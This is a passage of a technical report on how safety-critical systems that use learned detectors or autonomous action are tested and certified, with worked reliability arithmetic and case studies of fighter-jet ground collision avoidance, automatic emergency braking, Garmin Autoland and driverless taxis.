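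Whether tests are independent depends on what the developer counts as one test. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 300 during a ten-second encounter, but a detector that misses a person in one picture will probably miss her in the next, so the encounter is closer to one test than to 300. Farooq and colleagues took the cautious view and used the 25 recordings, not the 34,912 moments, as the units for their main statistical comparisons.

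Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. They count each decision by the monitor as one demand, and accept that successive decisions are at best approximately independent. They also restrict each count to one set of conditions, such as urban driving on a dry day at 10 to 15 metres per second.

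In one example, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. Most of the decisions concern ordinary driving, but a demand in IEC's sense is an occasion when the safety function is needed. If only 400 decisions called for intervention (an invented figure), the monitor failed on two of 400 demands, or 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 band. Dividing the two misses by all 50,000 decisions gives 0.00004, which would wrongly suggest SIL 4.

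Labelling the monitor's decisions also takes care. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. To find out which, someone has to reconstruct what the car would have done without the braking, and the answer depends on the model they use. Salako and Muhammad also examine logs that record a failure without saying whether it was a false alarm or a miss. They find that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously.

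TÜV SÜD, a large German certification body, says that there are still only a limited number of established procedures for turning AI test results into evidence with statistical validity and full traceability. It has partnered with QuantPi, whose platform tests a model from the outside and reports confidence limits. The platform can standardise the calculation, but the site operator still has to show that the test pictures resemble the site's own corridors.

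### Evidence from before the tests

The count doesn't use anything known about the detector before the tests, but a developer usually knows something, for example from simulations or earlier versions. Bayesian methods combine this knowledge with the test results. They need a prior, which is a statement of how likely each possible failure rate is before the tests begin.

Few people could honestly give a complete prior, but someone might be able to say that they are 80% confident the failure rate is below 0.001, an example from *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). Conservative Bayesian inference starts from such a partial statement and uses whichever prior consistent with it gives the most pessimistic answer.

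Take a developer who is 80% confident that a detector's failure probability per demand is at most 0.001, and who wants to show that it is below 0.01. The most pessimistic prior puts the 80% at exactly 0.001 and the other 20% just above 0.01, because a detector that only just misses the target is the hardest kind of bad detector to expose. After *n* demands without a failure, the developer's confidence is:

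0.8 × 0.999ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.99ⁿ)

This reaches 95% after 173 demands, compared with 299 from the simple count. The saving depends heavily on the prior:

| Confidence before testing that the failure probability is at most 0.001 | Failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 83 |
| 80% | 173 |
| 50% | 326 |

Strong prior evidence can therefore cut the number of tests by more than half, but with weak evidence this method needs more tests than the simple count. Decades of experience with similar switches can support a figure of 90% for a bumper switch. It is much less clear what could support that figure for a new network, since two networks with the same design can learn different things from different pictures. An assessor who doubts the 90% therefore has good reason to doubt that 83 tests are enough.

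The same approach can relax the other assumptions. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, apply it to tests whose results may depend on each other. Salako and Muhammad also describe work that applies evidence from an old version of a vehicle to a new one, if there are grounds to think the change was an improvement. They also describe deploying vehicles in stages, so that safe operation in each stage supports a slightly larger claim for the next. These methods make better use of a few hundred or a few thousand tests, but none of them can support a claim of one failure in a million hours from that many tests without a very strong prior.

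### Two detectors with a shared blind spot

A developer can add a second detector that works differently instead of testing the first for longer. The PROTECT project at Fraunhofer IKS combines learned and rule-based methods to detect people near a robot, and adds conventional motion detection. The institute has also developed a monitor that looks for parts of the body, so it can detect someone who is mostly hidden behind a machine.

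If two detectors each miss 1% of people and their misses are independent, both miss the same person once in 10,000 encounters on average. A shared cause of misses, such as steam, raises that rate. In 10,000 encounters, each detector misses 100 people. If steam causes a tenth of those misses, both detectors miss the same 10 people because of it. Their other 90 misses overlap by chance about 0.8 times, so the pair misses about 11 people instead of 1.

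Almost all of that 0.11% comes from the steam. Adding a third detector with the same weakness would reduce it only to 0.10%. Replacing one of the two with a detector that steam hardly affects, so that only a hundredth of the misses share a cause, would reduce it to about 0.02%.

The conditions that make both detectors fail are therefore the ones that matter. The body-part monitor helps with concealment, but if it uses the same picture as the main detector, a dirty lens can make both fail. Motion detection doesn't depend on what a person is wearing, though it may miss someone who stands still. Ultrasound works in the dark. Some jobs offer less choice of detector. For example, safe.trAIn (2025), a research project on driverless trains, assumes that only machine learning can detect obstacles in open surroundings, so a second detector there may well have been trained on similar pictures.

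The developer can estimate the overlap by running both detectors in the same encounters and counting how often both fail. But confirming a joint figure of 0.01% takes 29,956 encounters without a joint failure (the bottom row of the earlier table). Developers therefore tend to argue from the design that the detectors fail independently. That argument needs close attention, because an overlap of one tenth would be easy to overlook and would remove most of the benefit.

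### One system, two credits

The same arithmetic applies when steering and protection share a weakness, such as the dirty lens on the navigation camera. Suppose, with invented figures, that the inspection robot's navigation puts it on a collision course twice a year, and that a safeguard fails to stop it 5% of the time. If the two failures are independent, the expected rate is 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 collisions a year, or one every ten years.

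Suppose that 40% of the collision courses happen because the navigation can't detect something that the safeguard can't detect either. Those courses lead to 0.8 collisions a year. The other 1.2 courses a year add 1.2 × 0.05 = 0.06 collisions. The total is 0.86 collisions a year, nearly nine times the first figure.

This safeguard fails on 43% of real collision courses. A tester who placed obstacles in front of the robot at random could honestly report a failure rate of 5%, because obstacles that the navigation can't detect may be rare in the building as a whole. But they are common on collision courses, since the navigation steers around the others. The developer should therefore test the safeguard on courses where the navigation has failed to avoid an obstacle.

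Developers credit an autonomous system twice when they use it on both sides of this calculation. They might claim that good perception keeps collision courses down to two a year, and then that the same perception stops the robot in 95% of them. But if the network missed a pipe when it planned the path, it will probably miss the pipe again when it should brake. The shared part here could be far more than 40%.

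The developer can still claim credit for the system once. One option is to credit it with a low rate of collision courses and assign protection to a separate device. Another is to measure how often the robot hits something with both planning and braking working, and claim that single figure. The drawback of the second option is that the claim covers continuous operation, so the developer needs data from millions of hours rather than hundreds of demands.

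### What the certificates cover

Several companies now advertise certified AI for safety, but the certificates cover different things. Some cover a company's processes. SGS's *Geely Auto Secures AI Safety Process Certification under ISO/PAS 8800:2024* (2025) announces a certificate for the carmaker Geely's AI safety process. TÜV Rheinland (2026) issued its first certificate under the same specification for the management processes of a research centre at Dongfeng, another Chinese carmaker. Such certificates are evidence that a company develops AI in an orderly way, but they contain no miss rate for any detector.

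The scope of a product certificate needs checking. Cox (2026), in *Synopsys Achieves First ISO/PAS 8800 Certification for AI-Driven Automotive Systems*, reports a certificate for Synopsys. The company supplies chip designs and design software, so its certificate does not necessarily cover how well a trained network detects people.

Other certificates cover the hardware underneath the AI. Algorized (2026) announced a learned "Predictive Safety Engine" for robot arms, but the SIL 2 certification it cites belongs to the Texas Instruments radar sensor that feeds the engine. A radar can have very few electronic faults, and the software interpreting its signals can still mistake a person for a trolley. Mantis Robotics (2026) advertises an arm with "Physical AI", and SGS Fimko certified the arm's safety features to performance level d, a machinery rating roughly equivalent to SIL 2. The company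 describes the detection as range-based and doesn't say that any certified part is learned.

The German camera maker LUIS sells what it calls *The world's first safe AI camera*, citing secured hardware and reliable communication with the vehicle but no integrity level. A related model is certified by the German accident insurer for the construction industry under test principles for construction machines, which is not the same as having a safety integrity level (SIL). SICK, a major manufacturer of safety sensors, is still exploring AI-based sensing with Nvidia, according to the German trade magazine article *Sick und Nvidia entwickeln Dynamic Safety*.

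The closest example of a certified learned safety function is a camera sensor from the Czech company Invanta, which stops a machine when it detects a person in a critical zone. The Brno Region describes it as a camera with a neural network. In *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025), the company claims SIL 1 certification under EN 61508, the European edition of IEC 61508. If the certificate covers what the network detects, it is a precedent for giving a learned component credit, though only at SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level. However, this is the company's own claim, and the announcement doesn't name the certifier or give a detection rate.

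Sonair's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) rates an ultrasonic sensor as SIL 2 capable and does not mention machine learning. It states that the safety function is to detect people, body parts or hazardous objects above a stated size in a protective zone, and bring the machine to a safe state. The certificate therefore covers detection as well as the electronics. A BSI standard for sensors that protect people also distinguishes between the two, and gives special attention to the "dependability of the detection capability". It covers tests for environmental influences indoors and outdoors, and notes that sensors in public places may have to detect wheelchairs, walking sticks and infusion stands. A similar certificate for a learned detector would also have to identify the version of the trained network, because retraining could change which of these objects the network detects.

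## Systems in which autonomous action already protects people

Few learned detectors have safety certificates, but several kinds of machines already act on their own to protect people. Some fighter aircraft pull up before they hit the ground, cars brake for obstacles their drivers have missed, and some light aircraft can land themselves if the pilot passes out. Driverless taxis make every driving decision. All of these systems can fail by not acting when they should or by acting when they shouldn't, and engineers often hold the two failures to very different standards.

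### Ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they lose consciousness in a hard turn or are concentrating on a target. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites US Air Force statistics in which such crashes cause 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the company developed with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA, entered service on the F-16 in late 2014.

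The system combines navigation data, a model of the aircraft's performance and a digital map of the terrain to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, five times the force of gravity. The pilot doesn't have to approve the manoeuvre but can override it. A new mast that is missing from the stored terrain data would not trigger the system.

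Like the monitor in a Simplex system, Auto GCAS has to act while the aircraft can still recover. Suppose the aircraft dives at speed *v* and angle *γ*, takes a time *t* to roll upright, and then pulls up at *n* times gravity *g*. The height it loses is roughly:

*v* × *t* × sin *γ* + *v*² × (1 − cos *γ*) / (*g* × (*n* − 1))

An aircraft flying at 250 m/s that takes one second to roll and then pulls 5g needs about 340 m of height to recover from a 30-degree dive and about 1,010 m from a 60-degree dive. A system that always pulled up at 1,010 m would be safe in both dives, but it would interrupt many low-level manoeuvres the pilot had under control.

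The developers ranked the system's requirements in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. Air Combat Command describes the last two by saying that the system should activate only when needed to prevent a ground collision, and shall then manoeuvre the aircraft automatically. This ranking explains why the system waits so long to act. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes an early save in which it pulled an aircraft out of a steep strafing attack a split second before the aircraft would have hit the ground.

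If Auto GCAS fails to act, the pilot is in the same danger as in an aircraft without it. An unnecessary pull-up creates a new danger, such as a collision with another aircraft just above.

Published counts of saves disagree, and they are several years old or come from secondary reports. Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, in an undated account written around 2019. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives an older count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s to the 12 F-16s. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three F-22s, but Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that Lockheed Martin considers only one a definite save.

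Such disagreements are hard to avoid, because counting an event as a save requires a claim about what would have happened without the system. Popular Science reports two cases over Nevada in which the pilots had lost consciousness and the system activated at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped with the recovery. The Safety Center still credits the software with saving their lives.

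The Air Force Research Laboratory says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes of this kind, which would mean a failure probability of 0.02, in the SIL 1 band. Even if the system had worked on every one of 12 demands, the simple count used for the person detector would support only a failure probability below 0.22. Confirming 0.02 this way would take 149 demands without a failure, so the 98% presumably comes from analysis and tests. The saves are still persuasive evidence that the system works, because an unconscious pilot in a dive has almost no other way to survive.

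### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) protects people when a driver fails to brake for a vehicle or pedestrian ahead. A radar, a camera or both detect the object, and software estimates its distance and closing speed and whether it is in the car's path. The software divides the distance by the closing speed to get the time to collision. As that time runs out, the system warns the driver and then applies the brakes.

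The designer has to decide how late to brake. For a stationary obstacle, with brakes that take *t* seconds to respond and slow the car at *b*, the last chance to stop comes when the time to collision is:

*t* + *v* / 2*b*

A driver who steers instead has to move the car sideways by a distance *w*. At a sideways acceleration *a*, this takes √(2*w*/*a*), whatever the speed. With a response time of 0.2 seconds, braking at 8 m/s², and a sideways movement of 1.8 m at 5 m/s², the results are:

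| Speed | Last chance to stop by braking | Last chance to steer round |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 1.14 s before impact | 0.85 s before impact |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 2.08 s before impact | 0.85 s before impact |

At the higher speed, a system that brakes in time to stop will sometimes brake when the driver was about to change lanes. If the system waits until the driver can no longer steer around the obstacle, the car will hit the obstacle at about 24 m/s, with around a third less energy than if it hadn't braked.

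Studies of real crashes show a large benefit from autonomous emergency braking (AEB). *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems in reducing front-to-rear crash rates* (2017), by Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without these systems. Cars with both a collision warning and AEB ran into the vehicle ahead 50% less often, and cars with only a warning did so 27% less often. Her later study of pedestrian crashes found a reduction of about a quarter, but no evidence of a benefit on unlit roads in the dark. Buyers who choose safety equipment may also drive more carefully, and such studies can only partly adjust for that.

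A 50% reduction in crashes is good for road safety but weak as a claim for a safety function. If half the crashes that would have happened without AEB still happen with it, the system fails on about half of its real demands, while SIL 1 allows at most one failure in ten. This comparison slightly understates AEB's benefit, because AEB can also make the remaining crashes less severe, but it shows why carmakers can sell a very useful system without claiming that it will prevent any particular collision.

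### Missed braking and unwanted braking

The functional safety rules for cars widen this difference. The integrity level under ISO 26262 depends on the ratings for severity (up to 3), exposure (up to 4) and controllability (up to 3, where 3 means hard to control), and a useful shorthand is to add the three numbers. A total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total needs no integrity level, and neither does a malfunction that drivers can control in general, which scores 0 for controllability. An engineer might rate AEB like this:

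| Malfunction | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full braking for nothing on a motorway, with traffic close behind | 3 | 4 | 3 | Level D |
| The same error, with software that cuts the braking short | 2 | 4 | 2 | Level B |
| No braking for a stopped car, with an attentive driver | 3 | 4 | 0 | No level |
| No braking for a stopped car, with no driver | 3 | 4 | 3 | Level D |

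These ratings are illustrative and differ between companies, but they follow the usual reasoning. Unwanted braking is a hazard that the car creates, whereas if AEB fails to brake, the driver can still use the brake pedal, as in a car without AEB. The carmaker can therefore use strict engineering to prevent unwanted braking, such as independent checks on each braking command, while claiming little or no protection against missed braking.

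The third row depends on drivers continuing to pay attention. If they start to rely on AEB and look at their phones, the controllability rating is wrong.

False braking also has legal consequences. In 2021, Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars after a software update caused false collision warnings and sudden braking. American regulators can treat such a defect as an unreasonable risk even if the system prevents more crashes than it causes.

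A 2024 rule from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) tests for both failure to brake and unnecessary braking. From September 2029, it would require new cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. Cars would also have to drive over a steel plate and between two parked cars without braking hard. A trade association for carmakers challenged the rule in court in January 2025. Passing the tests would show that the brakes respond correctly in those situations, but a few dozen test runs can't establish how often a car brakes unnecessarily over years of ordinary driving.

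### Emergency landing for light aircraft

If the only pilot of a light aircraft passes out, the passengers will probably die. Garmin's Autoland system can take over and land. According to FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, three things can start it:

- The system senses erratic flying, steadies the aircraft and gets no response from the pilot.
- The aircraft descends automatically, for example after losing cabin pressure, and the pilot still doesn't respond.
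- A pilot or passenger presses a button.

The system makes more decisions than Auto GCAS does. It chooses an airport and runway based on the weather, wind, runway length and whether the airport has a control tower. It then plans a route around terrain, known obstacles and bad weather, warns other aircraft by radio, lands, and brakes to a stop. According to the FAA notice, it doesn't check for closed runways, avoid other aircraft, detect people on the runway or follow instructions from air traffic control. If it loses the GPS signal, it flies straight ahead and doesn't try to land until the signal returns.

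That list would be unacceptable for an ordinary landing system. Airliners that land automatically in fog need two or three redundant autopilots, radar altimeters and sets of navigation equipment, as well as suitably equipped airports. Garmin argued that an emergency system could meet lower reliability standards, and The Air Current reports that the FAA and EASA generally agreed. Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation business, described the loss of the crew as a "post-catastrophic" event. Neither Garmin nor the FAA would say which requirements they had relaxed, and Garmin would not disclose the software's assurance level.

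Suppose, with made-up figures, that pilots of single-pilot aircraft pass out once in ten million flight hours. If the emergency landing system then fails one time in 100, the two events together cause a crash once in a billion hours. An automatic landing system for everyday use would have to fail far less often to be as safe, because its use would not be limited to rare emergencies.

Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a twin-engine King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet over Colorado. The pilots were conscious and put on oxygen masks. Autoland activated automatically and landed the aircraft safely near Denver. Their company said the pilots left it on because of the complexity of the situation. In an early statement quoted in ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use*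 (2025), the FAA said only that the pilot had lost contact with air traffic control and that the system had been activated.

The approved flight manual limits Autoland to emergencies in which pilots are incapacitated, although pilots may depart from any rule as far as an emergency requires. The argument for a lower standard no longer holds when the pilots are conscious. If Autoland failed one time in 20, it would cut the risk by a factor of nearly 20 for an unconscious pilot who would otherwise almost certainly crash. But it would make a crash 500 times more likely for a crew on oxygen who would fail to land only one time in 10,000. The real figures are unknown, and the King Air's crew were ready to take over, which would reduce the risk.

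Taking over requires the crew to know what the system can't do. Autoland cannot abandon a landing and go round again, and The Air Current found that the manual does not mention this. The crew also could not change radio frequency without cancelling Autoland. Garmin had designed the controls mainly for frightened passengers, who might do harm by pressing the wrong button. The company is now reviewing some of its assumptions.

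Garmin Autoland expanded to new business jets during 2026, Walsh (2026) reports in *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*. By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft carried the system, but Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, knew of only one recorded real-world activation. That activation succeeded, but one success in one use is almost no statistical evidence of reliability, because a system that failed 94% of the time would still have a 6% chance of succeeding the first time it was used.

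Confidence in Autoland therefore comes from the testing and analysis done before that flight. Garmin began flight tests in 2014, made its first fully automated landing in early 2016, and analysed how the system could fail before its first certification in 2020. EASA's *Emergency Autoland* describes a later test with the Daher TBM 940 and French air traffic controllers, in which the aircraft landed, stopped and shut down without the pilot intervening.

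### Driverless taxis and the minimal risk condition

Auto GCAS, AEB and Autoland are additions to a vehicle that a person normally controls. A driverless taxi has to avoid collisions all day, and it also has to decide what to do when it can't continue. In that case it comes to a stable, stopped state, which the standards body SAE International calls a minimal risk condition. The vehicle might pull into a parking space, stop at the kerb or, if nothing better is available, stop in its lane.

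The word "minimal" refers mainly to the risk of a crash. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) collects cases in which stopping reduced that risk but increased others. San Francisco's emergency services reported at least 55 incidents of driverless taxis interfering with their work, and the fire department later put the number at 74. None definitely led to injury, but a stationary taxi delays a fire engine behind it because the crew has to deal with the taxi first.

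Many cars can also stop at once for the same reason, so a fallback that works for one car may fail for a fleet. In one case, a concert elsewhere in the city overloaded the mobile phone network and left a group of taxis stranded. Koopman and Widen asked what would happen in a power cut or an earthquake. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic signals. Waymo's taxis blocked junctions, and the company suspended its service. Waymo explained that its cars can treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff, and too many requests arrived at once.

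Pulling over can be more dangerous than stopping in place. In October 2023, another vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard but hit her. It then lost track of her and pulled over, dragging her underneath. Leaving the traffic lane is usually a reasonable fallback, but the taxi chose it based on a wrong estimate of where the pedestrian was. Choosing the fallback needed perception as careful as ordinary driving does.

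Recognising that a fallback is needed can be even harder. Driverless taxis have driven through emergency tape and into wet concrete at a construction site. Koopman and Widen suggest that a learned system may correctly identify the tape as thin plastic that can't damage the car, but not recognise it as a signal to keep out.

### What the taxi crash figures support

Waymo has published the most detailed crash comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). It compares Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers on similar roads in the same cities, using data to the end of January 2025. The biggest difference was in collisions between vehicles at junctions. Those with a reported injury were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval: 87% to 99%), and those in which an airbag inflated were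 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). Injury crashes with pedestrians and cyclists were also less frequent, and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more common.

This is much stronger evidence than a count of saves, because it includes failures as well as successes and covers millions of driverless miles. Waymo's researchers did the analysis, but the crash reports come from a federal database and other researchers can check them. The choice of human benchmark is more disputable. For example, human drivers don't report every minor crash, so a benchmark has to allow for unreported ones.

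The figures are weak evidence about deaths, because human drivers would average only 0.7 deaths in 56.7 million miles at the 2023 American rate of about 1.26 per 100 million vehicle miles. Showing with 95% confidence that a fleet has a lower rate would take about 240 million miles without a death, all driven with essentially the same software and on a typical mix of roads.

The crash rate also reflects the performance of the whole taxi, including its sensors, planner, fallback and remote staff, so it doesn't give a failure probability for the fallback alone. It doesn't count delays to fire engines either. A developer could use it to claim that the taxi crashes less often than a human driver, but not that the taxi's decision to pull over is safe.

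### Lower total risk and control of each hazard

The simplest argument for allowing such a taxi is that fewer people will be hurt. Kalra and Groves (2017), of the research organisation RAND, argue in *The Enemy of Good* that waiting for nearly perfect automated vehicles could lead to many avoidable deaths if earlier ones are somewhat safer than human drivers. Car companies use a similar standard, called positive risk balance, which requires an automated vehicle to cause less harm overall than human drivers. According to Koopman and Widen, Waymo and Cruise made it the main criterion in their public statements about safety.

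Functional safety engineers usually identify each hazard, reduce its risk to an acceptable level, and regard the vehicle as safe when no hazard remains unacceptable. This keeps them from excusing an obvious defect in one place because of a large benefit in another, but they can miss the total risk. If a car has 1,000 separate hazards and each causes a serious accident once in 100 million hours, the car has a serious accident about once in 100,000 hours. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, therefore strongly recommends adding the risks together.

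Koopman and Widen think both methods overlook who bears the risk. In one of their hypothetical cases, automation halves road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. A city with 100 road deaths a year, including 20 pedestrians, would then have 50, including 40 pedestrians. Pedestrians would face twice the risk, while the benefit would go entirely to people in vehicles. Koopman and Widen also point out that 11 of the fire department's 74 reports came from around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district of San Francisco.

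Under one proposal, a vehicle would be acceptably safe if it met a set of constraints. These could include limits on total risk and on the risk from each hazard, protections for particular groups, and a requirement to obey traffic law. For example, a taxi might have to leave the traffic lane whenever a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, whatever its software calculates about the risk of a collision. The vehicle would also have to detect when it has left the conditions it was designed for.

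The existing terms can arguably cover this already. McDermid and colleagues, for example, include the duty to give way to emergency vehicles in the safe operating concept. Koopman and Widen want the standard to be explicit because they expect companies that want to comply cheaply to choose the narrowest reading of a definition. Their concern is partly justified for ISO 26262, which covers only malfunctions.

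A more serious objection is that a constraint can lead to more deaths. If rolling slowly through empty junctions prevented more rear-end crashes than it caused other collisions, a rule to stop completely would increase total harm. Koopman and Widen accept that constraints may reduce the net benefit, but they would still require the stop, partly because a company that programs its cars to break the law would be negligent if one hit a pedestrian it had failed to detect.

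Their definition also doesn't settle what to do when constraints conflict. For example, a taxi may have to clear the lane for a fire engine when a pedestrian is standing in the only available space. Someone has to rank the constraints in advance. The authors describe their proposal as the start of a discussion.

Auto GCAS combines the two approaches. The case for fitting it is the number of pilots it saves, but the developers made "do no harm" the first requirement, so they would not accept a dangerous pull-up in exchange for more saves. A safety case for the inspection robot could do the same by limiting how often the robot's steering may cause it to hit a person, and then counting the collisions it prevents.

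### Features that recur in the accepted systems

ONR's test for a safety system is to imagine it removed and ask whether normal operation would continue. Applied to these four, it separates the taxi from the others:

| System | Does normal operation continue without it? | How often it acts | If it does nothing | Who or what can still help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | Yes | Rarely | The aircraft hits the ground | The pilot, if conscious |
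| AEB | Yes | Rarely | The car crashes, unless the driver reacts | The driver |
| Autoland | Yes | One recorded emergency | The aircraft almost certainly crashes, if nobody can fly it | Usually nobody |
| Driverless taxi | No | Continuously | The taxi has no other driver | A fallback stop and remote staff |

Of these features, a narrow task is the easiest to use in a safety case. Auto GCAS, AEB and Autoland all have tasks that don't require them to interpret a crowded street. Auto GCAS has one manoeuvre, so engineers can calculate when it will work. AEB can only brake. Autoland does much more, but it follows fixed procedures, and Garmin designed it to choose an airport using an algorithm that people can explain.

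A protective function that acts once in many years has few opportunities to do harm, and the rarity of emergencies helps keep the overall failure rate low. But rare activation also means that evidence from service accumulates very slowly. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is the exception, because millions of cars have it and together they are involved in enough crashes to study.

Having a person or guard as backup matters less when the alternative to the system is very bad. Regulators accepted Autoland even though nobody can take over when it is most needed, because the occupants had little chance without it. That reasoning doesn't apply to the inspection robot, which can usually stop before it reaches a crate, so its steering has to be compared with braking.

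Certification of autopilots for everyday use shows how much this baseline matters. Reliable Robotics, an American company, is developing an autopilot that would taxi, take off, fly and land a small cargo aircraft. According to The Air Current, the company is designing it to meet or exceed both the ordinary safety requirements for small aircraft and the existing standards for automatic landing, because the system is for normal use.
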